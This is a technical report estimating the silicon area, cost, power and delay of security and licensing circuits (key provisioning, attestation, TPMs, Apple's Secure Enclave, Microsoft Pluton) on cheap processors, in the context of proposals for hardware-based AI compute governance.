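# What security and licensing circuits would add to the cost, power and speed of cheap processors

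## What the added circuits do and how their cost is counted

Governance silicon means circuits added to a chip so that an outside party can identify the chip, check what it runs or limit its use. The outside party might be the manufacturer, a company's IT department, a regulator or the inspectors of a future treaty. Much of this circuitry is already in use. According to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, iPhones use it to block unauthorised apps, Google uses it to confirm that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centres, and game companies use it to catch cheats.

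Using such circuits to govern computation is a newer idea that comes mostly from AI policy, where the chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars and a little extra silicon hardly matters. Extra silicon can matter more in ordinary processors, which range from the chips in PCs and phones down to microcontrollers. Microcontrollers are small processors with their own memory on the same chip. They run appliances, toys and sensors, and can cost a few cents.

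### One device, from the factory to a remote check

Take a thermostat with a Wi-Fi connection and a microcontroller inside. (A phone would go through the same steps with a system-on-chip, or SoC, a single chip that holds the processor cores and most of the phone's other functions.)

Before a chip leaves the factory, a step called key provisioning gives it a unique secret key and a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches for that key. A machine on the test line can write the key into the chip, or the chip can generate it with its own random-number circuit and release only the matching public key, which lets others check the chip's signatures but not forge them. The secret key is usually stored in one-time-programmable memory, made of fuses or antifuses that the factory can write once and nobody can reset. The fuses are small, but a gate count leaves out the cost of time on the test line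 and of the guarded system that issues certificates.

When the owner plugs in the thermostat, it first runs code stored in read-only memory. This code and the circuits that guard the key form the root of trust, the small part of a chip that runs first, holds or derives the secret keys, and has to be trusted without further checks. The code computes a hash of the next program, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the program changes. It then checks the manufacturer's signature on that hash and runs the program only if the signature is valid. An old program with a known security hole would still have a valid signature, so the chip also stores a minimum version number in one-time-programmable memory, where the number can only go up.

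Attestation gives a remote party cryptographic proof of the device's identity and of the software it runs. A server sends the thermostat a nonce, a number used once. The thermostat signs the nonce together with the hashes from start-up and sends the result back. The server checks the signature against the certificate and compares the hashes with a list of approved software. Without the nonce, a hacked thermostat could replay an answer recorded before it was hacked. The proof covers only the software that ran at start-up, so an attacker who breaks in later may leave the hashes unchanged.

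A licence check goes further, because it can stop the device. It uses a licensing counter, a circuit that counts down an allowance of use and blocks operation at zero until a valid licence arrives. This time the chip issues the nonce, the licensing authority signs it along with a fresh allowance, and the chip verifies the signature. The chip must hold the authority's public key where the owner can't replace it, but it needs no secret for this. CNAS proposes similar "operating licenses", which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically.

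Designers can put these functions in several places. Many PCs use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standardised security component that stores keys and signs reports about the software a computer has started. It can be a separate chip or a firmware TPM, which is protected software that provides the same functions on an existing processor. Other devices carry a secure element, a separate tamper-resistant chip that holds keys and performs the cryptography. The remaining option is to build the circuits into the main chip, where gate counts matter most.

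### Whose chips the proposals are about

Almost none of the policy writing concerns cheap processors like those in thermostats. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* sorted the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements, which include on-chip verification, offline licensing and kill switches. Their taxonomy covers AI accelerators and excludes consumer GPUs and CPUs, leaving to later research whether those chips could also be used to break an agreement. They rely on this restriction when they argue that monitoring still works at lower computing thresholds, partly because it need not cover older and general-purpose chips without built-in security. CNAS also focuses on data-centre chips, and says only that "some limited mechanisms" might be useful on consumer GPUs if those came under export control.

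Cost gets little attention even for accelerators. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms and criticized policy papers for invoking them without assessing whether they can be built or at what cost. One of the few figures Ansari reports is for a licensing design made of small security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand such blocks would use less than 1% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

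That percentage does not show how much the circuits would add to a cheap chip. Forty thousand transistors make about 10,000 simple logic gates. *RISC-V System-on-Chip Design*, by Harris, Stine and colleagues, lists cell areas that imply roughly 14,000 gates for the logic of a minimal 32-bit processor core. A single 10,000-gate block would be about two-thirds the size of that core.

### From gates to cents

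Chipmakers print many copies of a chip on a silicon wafer, usually 300 mm across, and saw them apart. A foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs) charges by the wafer, so added circuits cost money by taking up area:

silicon cost per chip = added area × wafer price ÷ (usable wafer area × yield)

Yield is the share of chips that work. The added area comes from a second formula:

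added area = number of gates × area per gate ÷ utilisation, plus the area of any added memory

Gate counts are given in gate equivalents (GE). One GE is the area of a two-input NAND gate, a basic logic element with four transistors, and 1 kGE is a thousand of them. Engineers run a design through synthesis software, which builds it out of cells from a foundry's library, then add up the cell areas and divide by the area of the NAND cell. *BitLogic* (2026), a paper on neural networks in logic gates, follows this procedure and reports 109,073 gates for one design when built for maximum throughput and 40,004 when built to use the fewest resources. A published count therefore applies only to a particular speed target. Utilisation is the share of the area that gates fill, since wires and spacing need room too.

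The unit is useful because it hardly depends on the process node, which is the generation of manufacturing technology, such as 90 nm or 7 nm. Smaller numbers mean denser and more expensive silicon. Area and price do depend on the node, so the formulas need separate figures for each node. Three nodes cover most of the range: 90 nm for cheap microcontrollers, 28 nm for mid-range chips, and 7 nm for PC and phone processors.

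The figure for gate area at 90 nm is fairly reliable, because two estimates nearly agree. *Nanomodular Electronics* (2023) gives a density of 1.45 million transistors per mm², or about 2.8 µm² per NAND gate. Harris and colleagues list an inverter, the simplest gate, at 1.96 µm² in a 90 nm library. A NAND gate is typically about 1.5 times as large, which gives 2.9 µm². Applying the same ratio to their 28 nm inverter, which is 0.252 µm², gives 0.38 µm² for a NAND gate.

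The 7 nm figure is less reliable. *A fully parallel densely connected probabilistic Ising machine with inertia* (2026) uses 0.027 µm² per NAND gate, from an academic model of a 7 nm process. Shrinking the 28 nm gate in proportion to the node names would give 0.024 µm², but Harris and colleagues note that the names stopped tracking gate length around 2009. Real 7 nm gates are probably somewhat larger than 0.027 µm². The Ising machine paper also adds 50% for overhead, equivalent to a utilisation of two-thirds, which is a reasonable and slightly cautious value for all three nodes.

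Wafer prices are harder to establish, because foundries don't publish them. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (Du, Huang and Zardini, 2026) uses $5,000 for 28 nm. The 90 nm price has to be estimated from prices at nearby nodes. The same paper gives $3,500 for 65 nm, while *Flexible Phased Array Sheets* (2023) assumes $2,000 for that node. *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* (2021), a study of smart-card chips, gives €2,000–2,500 per wafer. A 90 nm estimate of $3,000 is towards the high end given these figures, which seems right after this year's price rises.

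The usual price given for a 7 nm wafer is $9,346, from a 2020 model by the Georgetown think tank CSET, as reported in CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs 17000*. *CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025), a cost model for chips assembled from several dies, uses 13 cents per mm² at 7 nm, but that figure comes from a press report on CSET's prices, so it adds no independent evidence. Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, argues that CSET's method sets prices too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm. Jones sells a competing model, but the reasoning is sound. TSMC, the largest foundry, writes its equipment off over five years, after which the cost of making a wafer falls by more than half. CSET applied one depreciation rate to every node, even though old nodes are cheap largely because their factories are already paid for.

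Prices have since risen. 丰 (2026), in *晶圆代工业，集体涨涨涨*, reports increases of 10–45% for mature nodes at several foundries during 2026, and TSMC plans to charge 5–10% more at 7 nm and below in 2027. TrendForce (2026), in *Mature Node Repricing*, says the increases on older nodes could last through 2027. Rounding the 7 nm price up to $10,000 allows for some of these increases.

That leaves usable area and yield. A 300 mm wafer has 70,686 mm² of surface. Square chips don't fill a circle, and the standard formula for the loss, which Du and colleagues use, is

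chips per wafer = π(D/2)² ÷ A − πD ÷ √(2A)

with D the wafer's diameter and A the area of one chip. For a 10 mm² chip it gives about 6,860, a loss of 3%. Saw cuts take a little more. Yield depends on size as well. With the defect densities in Du and colleagues, at least 98% of 10 mm² chips would work at 65 nm or 28 nm, whereas the defect rate in *CATCH* would spoil about a quarter of 100 mm² chips at 7 nm. A round 60,000 mm² of working silicon per wafer is a bit pessimistic for microcontrollers and optimistic for large phone chips. On those terms the three nodes compare like this:

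| | 90 nm | 28 nm | 7 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of one gate (µm²) | 2.8 | 0.38 | 0.027 |
| Area including wiring room (µm²) | 4.2 | 0.57 | 0.041 |
| Price of a 300 mm wafer | $3,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Cents per mm² of working silicon | 5.0 | 8.3 | 17 |
| Cents per kilobyte of working memory (SRAM) | 0.07 | 0.01 | at most 0.02 |

*Emulating a large memory with a collection of small ones* (2012) gives the density of SRAM, the fast memory built alongside logic, as about 779 KB per mm² at 28 nm. The memory row uses this figure for 28 nm and scales it by the square of the node's size for 90 nm. That scaling no longer holds by 7 nm, so the entry there assumes that a memory cell is no larger than at 28 nm. At the older nodes, a kilobyte takes the space of two or three thousand gates, so a security block's buffers can take up about as much area as its logic.

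A circuit of 10,000 gates, about the size of one of those licensing blocks, occupies 0.042 mm² at 90 nm (10,000 × 4.2 µm²) and costs 0.21 cents. At 28 nm it occupies 0.0057 mm² and costs 0.05 cents, and at 7 nm it occupies 0.0004 mm² and costs less than a hundredth of a cent. For a million chips, the circuit would cost about $2,100 at 90 nm, $470 at 28 nm and $70 at 7 nm. Silicon costs three times as much per mm² at 7 nm as at 90 nm, but each mm² holds a hundred times as many gates, so the same circuit adds the most cost to the cheapest chips. It would take up 4% of a 1 mm² microcontroller at 90 nm.

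These figures are accurate to within about a factor of two. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that wafer prices could rise 20% from early 2027, which would raise each cost by 20%. Costs for the newest phone processors are well above those in the table. TrendForce relays a reported price of around $30,000 for a TSMC wafer at 2 nm, or 50 cents per mm².

Added circuits sometimes don't increase the cost of the silicon. *CATCH* sets a chip's area to the largest of the areas needed for its circuits, the dies stacked on it, and the pads that connect it to the outside. A small chip with many connections may have unused space in the middle, where a few thousand gates can fit without making the chip bigger.

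### What the silicon figure leaves out

Some other costs need to be counted separately. Extra parts, such as a separate TPM or secure element, add to the bill of materials, which is the cost of all the parts in a finished device. They also need board space and assembly.

Per-unit handling covers testing each chip and giving it a key. The smart-card study assumes a 10 mm² chip, €0.15 for testing and €0.08 for packaging. Its formula gives a total of about €0.60 per chip, of which only €0.37 is silicon. Test cost grows with time on the tester, so Graening and colleagues multiply the number of test patterns by the time to load each one and by the tester's cost per second. If added circuits kept a smart-card chip on the tester 10% longer, testing would cost an extra €0.015, several times the silicon cost of 10,000 gates at 90 nm.

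Non-recurring cost is what a company pays once for design, verification and certification, however many chips it makes. The cost per chip depends on how many are made and on when the circuit is added. A circuit planned into a new chip shares the masks, the stencils for printing the wafer, that the chip needs anyway. Adding the circuit to an existing chip means buying new masks. *Flexible Phased Array Sheets* assumes $500,000 for a 65 nm mask set, which is 50 cents a chip over a million chips and half a cent over a hundred million.

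### Power and delay

Power also has to be counted in two parts. A circuit draws standing power whenever it has a supply voltage, because transistors leak current even when they are off. It uses more energy when it operates, because each switching gate charges and discharges a tiny capacitance.

Harris and colleagues give leakage per inverter as 0.13 nW at 130 nm, 2.0 nW at 90 nm and 1.1 nW at 28 nm. If an average gate leaks about as much as an inverter, 10,000 gates at 90 nm draw 20 µW continuously. That is negligible in a PC, but it would empty a common coin cell, which stores about 2,400 joules, in just under four years. The designer of a battery-powered sensor would have to switch the block off between uses or choose slower, less leaky transistors.

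A single cryptographic check uses little energy. One arithmetic unit in the same course material uses 0.28 femtojoules per µm² per clock cycle at 28 nm. At that rate, 10,000 gates running for a million cycles, a generous allowance for one check, would use about one microjoule. The same gates leak nearly a joule a day, so in a thermostat that attests once a day, leakage would account for almost all the energy they use.

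Delay also comes in two forms. Start-up delay happens once, while the root of trust checks the software. A hashing circuit that takes in one byte per cycle at 100 MHz needs 10 milliseconds for a megabyte of code. Running delay slows everything afterwards. It occurs when ordinary work has to wait for a check, for instance on every memory access, or when the check lengthens the slowest chain of gates, which sets the clock speed. The minimal core in Harris and colleagues has a clock period of about 3 nanoseconds at 130 nm, and a typical gate there takes 0.1 nanoseconds. One extra gate on the slowest path would therefore slow the core by about 3%, but it would have no effect on speed if added to a path with time to spare.

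## The Trusted Platform Module as a separate chip and as firmware

Windows 11 officially requires a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), so most new PCs have one. A separate chip probably adds a dollar or more to the bill of materials. A firmware TPM adds almost nothing to it, but shares the PC's processor, memory and storage with the owner's programs. In 2022 this sharing made many AMD computers stutter for a second or two at a time.

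### Recording start-up and signing a quote

A TPM contains Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), each of which holds one hash. The discrete chip in Infineon's *OPTIGA™ TPM SLB 9672 TPM2.0* (2022) has 24 of them. Software can't write a value of its own choosing into a PCR. It can only "extend" the register, which mixes a new measurement into the old value:

new PCR value = H(old PCR value ‖ measurement)

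Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, ‖ joins two bit strings, and the measurement is the hash of a program or some settings.

When a PC powers on, the start-up PCRs go to a fixed value, usually zero. The first code to run hashes the next piece of firmware, sends that hash to the TPM, and only then hands over control. The firmware does the same for the boot loader, and the boot loader for the operating system. After two programs A and B, a PCR that started at zero contains

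H(H(0 ‖ hash of A) ‖ hash of B)

If B is malicious, its hash is already in the chain, because A measured it before it ran. B can extend the PCR again, but to restore an innocent value it would have to find an input that hashes to a chosen output, which nobody knows how to do for SHA-256. The main processor usually does the bulk hashing and sends the TPM only 32 bytes per program, so even a slow TPM can keep up.

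A final PCR value reveals very little by itself, so the firmware keeps a log of every measurement in ordinary memory. Anyone who receives the log can repeat the chain of hashes and check whether it ends at the PCR value. The log needs no protection, because changing an entry would change the final hash.

A signed report of the PCRs is called a quote. The remote server picks some PCRs and sends a nonce, and the TPM returns

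signature = Sign(attestation key, H(chosen PCR values) ‖ nonce)

along with a few details such as its clock. The attestation key is private to the TPM. Certificates tie it to the endorsement key, the identity that the manufacturer gave the chip during key provisioning. The server makes the same checks as in the thermostat example, except that it first replays the log so that it can check each program separately.

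The TPM's record of how the computer started is reliable only if the two reset together. If an attacker could reset the TPM alone, hacked software could feed it the measurements of a clean start-up. *fTPM* (Raj, Saroiu and colleagues, 2015) notes that modern specifications require a protected reset signal for this reason.

A TPM can withhold a secret, but it doesn't stop a computer from running anything. Microsoft's BitLocker uses a TPM to protect a disk by having it release the decryption key only if the PCRs match an earlier snapshot. In a licensing scheme, a TPM could report that a PC had started unapproved software, but another circuit would have to block that software.

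### Discrete, integrated and firmware TPMs

The TPM standard covers several kinds of hardware. *TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka and colleagues, 2024) collected keys, signatures and timings from 78 TPM versions by six vendors. A discrete TPM is a separate chip with some protection against tampering. An integrated TPM is dedicated hardware inside the processor package. A firmware TPM on a PC usually runs on a small core separate from the main ones.

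For governance, the owner of the computer may be the attacker, and each form of TPM is vulnerable in a different way. A discrete chip is connected to the processor by exposed wires. Someone with physical access can read the signals on them, or insert a device that changes the measurements sent to the TPM. Firmware and integrated TPMs have no such wires, but researchers extracted the entire internal state of AMD's firmware TPMs on Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors by disturbing the supply voltage.

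Ordinary bugs can be just as damaging. Svenda and colleagues found that some older Intel firmware TPMs always used the same value for 32 bits of the secret random number that goes into each elliptic-curve signature. Nine signatures were enough to work out the private key. Anyone who got an attestation key this way could sign quotes for software that had never run, and a later firmware update wouldn't secure a key that was already exposed.

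Of the 85 official TPM 2.0 certifications in the study, 83 went to the discrete-chip makers Infineon, STMicroelectronics and Nuvoton, and the other two to Microsoft's virtual TPMs. Intel's and AMD's firmware TPMs had none, and neither did integrated TPMs. That might matter to a regulator who wanted certified parts, although several certified chips turned out to have serious flaws too.

### The price and power of a separate chip

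Retail prices are a poor guide to what a PC maker pays for a TPM. Add-on modules sold for $20 to $170 in March 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Issues Fix and Workaround for Ryzen's fTPM Stuttering Issues*, but that price covers a small circuit board, a connector, packaging and the shop's margin as well as the chip. A PC maker buys only the chip and solders it to the motherboard.

PC makers negotiate volume prices privately, so the price here is an estimate. The smart-card study puts the cost of making a 10 mm² secure chip at about €0.60. A discrete TPM is a similar product, a small secure controller with its own non-volatile memory, but its price must also cover a 32-pin package, an expensive certification and the maker's profit. About $1–3 per chip seems reasonable for large orders. Two dollars would be 0.4% of the price of a $500 PC and four times the price of a 50-cent microcontroller.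 It would also be about a thousand times the 0.21 cents of silicon in a 10,000-gate block at 90 nm, though a block that size does much less than a TPM.

ABI Research's *Product, Pricing & Manufacturing Analysis of Hardware-Based Trusted Platform Modules* (2026) describes a stagnant market with falling prices. PC demand is declining, and TPMs compete with secure elements and secure microcontrollers, which are often cheaper. Certified chips still sell at a premium. Meanwhile, wafers are becoming more expensive. Silicon accounts for €0.37 of the smart-card chip's cost, so this year's 10–45% wafer price increases at mature nodes would add €0.04–0.17 to the cost of a similar chip.

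Power is easier to estimate, at least on standby. Infineon's SLB 9672 typically draws 120 µA in that state. The automotive chip in Infineon's *OPTIGA™ TPM SLI 9670 TPM2.0* (2024) draws 110 µA and runs at 1.8 or 3.3 volts. At those voltages, the chips use 0.2 to 0.4 milliwatts on standby. A 50 watt-hour laptop battery could supply that for at least 14 years. The coin cell from the earlier example would last two to five months, compared with almost four years when powering a bare 10,000-gate block.

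A TPM draws far more current when active than in standby, but only briefly, because chips such as Infineon's SLB 9670 enter a low-power state automatically. An active current of about 20 mA is a plausible assumption for a small controller doing cryptography. At 3.3 volts, a signature that takes 0.2 seconds would then use about 13 millijoules. Standby uses up to 35 joules a day, as much as about 2,600 signatures. Even if the active current were twice as high, a device that attested once an hour would use nearly all of its TPM energy in standby.

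### How long a TPM takes to sign

Producing a quote mostly means computing one signature, and TPMs have been slow at that. In February 2017, developers on a Linux mailing list discussed whether TPMs were fast enough for containers, the small isolated packages in which servers run programs. One measurement in the thread was 810 ms for a quote and 635 ms for verifying a signature. Greg Wettstein then measured 600 ms for a quote and 100 ms for verification on a PC with an Intel Kaby Lake processor, which still added noticeably to the time a container takes to start.

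Bottomley (2017), in *tpm2-space*, argued that software should not send every operation to the TPM. In a VPN service, for example, only the signature that proves the client's identity needs the TPM's secret key. The main processor can verify certificates and encrypt the traffic, which cuts the TPM's load from thousands of operations a second to about one an hour. The same reasoning applies to attestation. A quote that takes 800 ms adds almost no load if a verifier requests it once a day, but requesting one every second would keep the TPM busy 80% of the time.

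Svenda and colleagues provide a broader and newer set of timings. They plot many of their medians without printing the numbers, so the table has gaps:

| TPM | Form | One signature | New RSA key |
|---|---|---|---|
| STMicroelectronics | Discrete | 210–222 ms (ECDAA) | – |
| Nuvoton | Discrete | 65–68 ms (ECDAA) | similar to Microsoft's code |
| Infineon | Discrete | – | similar to Microsoft's code |
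| Intel | Firmware | 101–103 ms (ECDAA) | – |
| AMD code on Pluton | Integrated | 207 ms (RSA-1024) | 0.41 s |
| Microsoft code on Pluton | Integrated | 51 ms (RSA-1024) | 2.1 s |

ECDAA is an elliptic-curve signature for anonymous attestation, which shows that a genuine TPM signed without revealing which one. Each of those times comes from a single, fairly old firmware version, and they can't be compared directly with the RSA times. The two Pluton times for creating a new key are probably for 1,024-bit keys, because they differ by the factor of five that Svenda and colleagues report for that length.

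A buyer can't infer the speed of a TPM from its form or its age. Firmware TPMs are usually faster than discrete ones, but in the ECDAA column, Nuvoton's discrete chip is faster than Intel's firmware. The researchers' full set of tests typically took tens of minutes on a firmware TPM and up to ten hours on a discrete one. Later versions of Intel's TPM also signed faster, except that the one in Comet Lake processors was almost ten times slower than the one in Jasper Lake.

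The speed of Pluton, Microsoft's security processor inside other companies' CPUs, depends heavily on the code it runs. The study tested it in two AMD chips, a desktop Ryzen 9 7950X with AMD's TPM code and a laptop Ryzen 7 PRO 7840U with Microsoft's. AMD's code took about 135 ms to return a random number, while AMD's older firmware TPMs took less than 3 ms. AES encryption took 210 ms with AMD's code and 26 ms with Microsoft's. AMD's code also slowed down with use. After it had created 1,000 symmetric or elliptic-curve keys, creating another took about 14 ms longer.

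Yet AMD's code generated RSA keys five times faster than Microsoft's at 1,024 bits and more than twice as fast at 2,048 bits. Svenda and colleagues suspect that AMD moves only key generation outside Pluton, to a faster part of the processor. This might expose the new private key to a less protected environment, and an outsider who sees only the TPM's responses would have trouble detecting it.

RSA keys take so long to generate because the TPM has to test random numbers until it finds two large primes. A discrete TPM usually needs seconds but can, by chance, need minutes, and in a factory the whole batch has to wait for the slowest chip. The TPM standard originally required each chip to generate its own endorsement key. It now lets manufacturers generate the key elsewhere and inject it, and the study found signs that Infineon and Nuvoton had done so. Infineon's SLB 9672 shortens the wait in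 later use by preparing up to seven RSA key pairs in advance.

### What a firmware TPM borrows

Phone makers had little room for a separate chip and worried about its cost and power use. Microsoft therefore wrote a TPM in software for its ARM-based Surface tablets and Windows phones, and Raj and colleagues describe how it works. The software relies on TrustZone, a feature of many ARM processors that splits one processor into a normal world and a secure world. An extra bit on each memory access marks which world it came from, and the hardware blocks the normal world from secure memory.

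TrustZone alone wasn't enough, so Microsoft required three more hardware features. The first was a fuse holding a secret number unique to the device, which only the secure world could read. The second was a source of true randomness. The third was flash storage with a replay-protected block, which uses a key and a write counter to stop an attacker from restoring old contents. The firmware also reserved the first 32 MB of main memory for the secure world.

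A phone can spare all this, and it needs the flash storage anyway. A microcontroller that costs a few cents has no flash chip of this kind and may have only a few kilobytes of working memory, thousands of times less than 32 MB. A firmware TPM is therefore nearly free only on a device that is already fairly capable. Some of the borrowed parts can also be slow. If the TPM needed 500 random bits to start and the device's randomness source supplied 20 bits per second, the TPM would wait 25 seconds.

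Raj and colleagues compared firmware TPMs on four commercial mobile devices with three discrete TPM 2.0 chips. On everyday commands, the slowest firmware TPM was faster than the fastest discrete chip, by a factor ranging from 2.4 for decryption to 15 for sealing a secret. The firmware was faster because it ran on phone processors at 1.2 to 2.2 GHz, while discrete chips contain much slower microcontrollers.

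The results for creating RSA keys were less one-sided. Over ten runs each, the firmware TPMs averaged between 1.7 and 11.6 seconds and the discrete chips between 4.5 and 15.4, so the fastest discrete chip beat the slowest firmware TPM. That chip returned its first three keys in 0.3 seconds each and then slowed to between 2 and 10 seconds, probably because it had used up a stock of primes found while idle.

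The operating system had to wait while the secure world ran these long searches, and a pause of several seconds could make it unstable. A separate chip wouldn't cause this problem. Microsoft's solution was to have the TPM save its progress in memory and return a special code if a command takes too long. The operating system then runs for a while and calls the TPM again to continue. The search still takes just as long, but the rest of the device keeps responding.

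Storage caused a similar difficulty. During start-up, the device's firmware unloads its storage drivers before the operating system loads its own. In that gap the TPM can't record a wrong PIN, so an attacker might guess, restart and guess again. Microsoft's TPM therefore sets a warning flag in advance. If the device restarts during the gap, the TPM responds as if to an attack and locks itself, typically for several minutes. This also locks out an owner whose battery dies during the gap.

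The most important limitation for licensing is the clock. Microsoft's TPM updates its clock only when the secure world runs, and a compromised operating system can prevent that. The TPM can still enforce a lockout, since stopping the clock only makes the lockout longer, but it can't safely issue a key that expires after an hour, because stopping the clock would keep the key valid forever. A licence with an expiry date would fail in the same way, so a licensing scheme on such a device would need a better clock or a counter that the operating system couldn't stop.

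### AMD's stuttering computers

AMD's firmware TPM avoided the cost of a separate chip by storing its data in the motherboard's flash chip, which also holds the BIOS, the computer's start-up firmware. According to Guru3D, owners of AMD Ryzen PCs complained from about January 2022 of repeated brief freezes, in which the picture went jerky, the sound broke up and the mouse pointer stuck. Tom's Hardware describes pauses of one to two seconds, several times a day, during any kind of work. They affected Windows 10 and 11 on desktop systems with processors from the Zen+ to the Zen 3 generation.

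AMD acknowledged the fault in March 2022 (BetaNews, *AMD confirms system stutter problem for Windows 10 and Windows 11 Ryzen*, 2022). On some systems the firmware TPM occasionally carried out unusually long transactions with the motherboard's flash, and the computer could become unresponsive until they finished. AMD didn't explain in its notice why the rest of the computer had to wait for the flash.

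As a workaround, AMD told owners who needed a TPM to install a discrete one, which has its own memory and so doesn't use the motherboard's flash. Owners first had to turn off BitLocker or back up their data, since the firmware TPM held the keys. Many laptops had no socket for a module. According to Tom's Hardware, most users switched the firmware TPM off, which also removed its security functions.

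The permanent fix was a BIOS update with new code for handling the flash. AMD expected the first versions in early May 2022, but each motherboard and computer maker had to test the update and release it. Nine months later, AMD engineer Limonciello (2023) wrote in *tpm* that few had done so. By then the problem had spread to Linux. Version 6.1 had begun to draw random numbers from the TPM by default, and this regular use triggered the stutter on machines with the old firmware.

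Limonciello's first patch stopped Linux from using the random number generator on AMD firmware TPMs with versions known to be faulty. Users kept reporting stuttering, some of them on machines whose firmware supposedly contained the fix. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, wanted to disable the feature because any PC with the fixed firmware also had a processor instruction for random numbers. Limonciello later disabled it for every AMD firmware TPM, but the patch's check for AMD hardware malfunctioned on some Intel machines. Phoronix's *Linux Fix Incoming For Intel Fallout After The Kernel Disabled Buggy AMD* reports that five systems in Intel's lab crashed and restarted when going to sleep, until another patch fixed the problem.

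In the same discussion, Torvalds (2023), in *tpm*, guessed that the pauses might occur because the BIOS uses one lock for many jobs, so a request to the TPM has to wait behind something unrelated. AMD's account doesn't confirm this, but the guess fits the pauses' random timing. Torvalds estimated that the processor's own instruction takes hundreds of cycles, or perhaps a few thousand, which is about a microsecond at most.

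Four pauses of 1.5 seconds add up to six seconds a day, or less than 0.01% of the time, so they would barely change an average and a standard speed test would probably miss them. Owners still found them bad enough to turn off the TPM or pay $20 or more for a module. Computer makers had saved perhaps $2 per PC by leaving out a separate chip, but support work, BIOS updates and about half a year of Linux patches offset some of that saving.

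A licensing circuit could have the same problem more often. It has to save its remaining allowance regularly, or the owner could restore some of it by cutting the power. If it wrote to the motherboard's flash every few minutes, slow writes would become part of normal use. A designer could avoid this by giving the circuit a little non-volatile memory of its own, which would take some extra silicon.

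## Apple's Secure Enclave and Microsoft Pluton

Apple and Microsoft both put a small, isolated computer inside a device's main chip to protect its keys. Apple's Secure Enclave has its own non-volatile storage, so it avoids the waits for shared flash that made AMD's computers stutter. Neither company publishes the area of its block, and there seems to be no reliable public estimate from outside experts. The known parts of an early Pluton suggest that the silicon costs very roughly 3 to 6 cents on newer nodes and nearly 20 cents at 90 nm.

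### Inside the Secure Enclave

Apple introduced the Secure Enclave with the iPhone 5s in 2013 and now builds it into its phones, tablets, watches and computers. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, it has its own processor, which runs a separate operating system and nothing else. A separate processor helps because programs that share a core can sometimes work out each other's secrets from small differences in timing. *Demystifying the Secure Enclave Processor*, by Mandt, Solnik and Wang, identified the processor in early versions as a small 32-bit ARM core running at about 300–400 MHz. The same chips had two to four more of these cores for jobs such as controlling flash storage, so Apple could reuse a core it already had.

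The enclave has its own boot ROM, which checks the signature on the enclave's operating system at start-up. If the signature is wrong, the enclave stays unusable until the next reset. A hardware engine performs AES encryption, and a public-key accelerator handles RSA and elliptic-curve operations. Both can use keys that even the enclave's operating system can't read. A random number generator supplies new keys, and monitoring circuits stop the enclave's clocks if the voltage or frequency leaves the safe range.

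Each chip also has a unique secret key stored in fuses. Since the A9 generation of iPhone chips, the enclave has generated this key itself in the factory, so neither Apple nor its suppliers have a copy.

The enclave needs far more working memory than the 4,096 bytes of dedicated RAM that Mandt and colleagues found in it, so it uses part of the device's main memory. A circuit called the Memory Protection Engine encrypts each block before writing it there and attaches a tag computed with a secret key. The engine checks the tag when it reads the block back, and if the tag doesn't match, the enclave stops accepting requests until the device restarts.

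An attacker might still replace a block and its tag with older copies. To guard against this, the engine has, since the A11, given each block a number that changes with every write and included it in the tag. The numbers form a tree in which each level protects the one below, so only the top has to stay in memory inside the enclave. Every read involves checking several levels. Apple says this has no performance trade-off but gives no measurements. Any delay would affect the enclave's own memory accesses, not those of ordinary apps.

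The Secure Enclave keeps permanent data in a separate part, connected by its own wires. At first this was a plain memory chip. Since the A12, Apple has used a Secure Storage Component with its own ROM, random number generator, secret key, cryptography engines and tamper detection. The Secure Enclave therefore adds a part to the bill of materials as well as circuits to the main chip. Apple doesn't publish the part's price, but the part resembles the smart-card chip that costs about €0.60 to make.

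Storage components in devices released since autumn 2020 can also count passcode attempts. Each "counter lockbox" uses 34 bytes to store an 8-bit counter, an 8-bit limit and two 128-bit values for checking the passcode. The component increments the counter before it checks a guess, so cutting the power after a wrong guess doesn't restore the attempt. A correct passcode resets the counter to zero, and exceeding the limit erases the lockbox. A licensing counter could likewise deduct some of the allowance before it permits the work.

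### Why a passcode takes 80 milliseconds

An iPhone is designed to take about 80 milliseconds to test a passcode. According to Apple's *Passcodes and passwords*, the device combines the passcode with the chip's secret key and repeats the calculation enough times to produce that delay. Because the secret key can't leave the chip, an attacker has to make every guess on the phone itself and can't spread the work over faster computers.

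A six-character passcode of lower-case letters and digits has 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, combinations. At 80 milliseconds each, trying them all would take five and a half years. Trying every four-digit passcode would take only 13 minutes, and every six-digit one 22 hours, so short passcodes need a second defence. The enclave imposes a one-minute wait after the fourth wrong attempt, rising to eight hours after the ninth, and the tenth disables the phone. Restarting the phone during a wait restarts the wait.

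A faster chip has to repeat the calculation more times, which keeps the delay at about 80 milliseconds, so the figure doesn't show how slow the security hardware is. MacRumors' *Apple's Unbreakable iOS Device Encryption Highlighted* (2012) gave the same figure a year before the first Secure Enclave. The delay also doesn't belong in an estimate for licensing, because a licence check relies on a long cryptographic key that nobody could guess at any speed.

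### What Pluton adds to a PC chip

Microsoft first used Pluton in the Xbox One in 2013 and announced it for PCs in 2020. *Understanding the Microsoft Pluton security processor* (Sakib, 2025) describes parts much like Apple's: a dedicated processor core, read-only memory, a random number generator, and engines for hashing, AES, RSA and elliptic curves. The main difference is that Pluton's firmware uses SRAM inside the block as its working memory, which takes up more silicon but keeps the firmware out of the PC's main memory.

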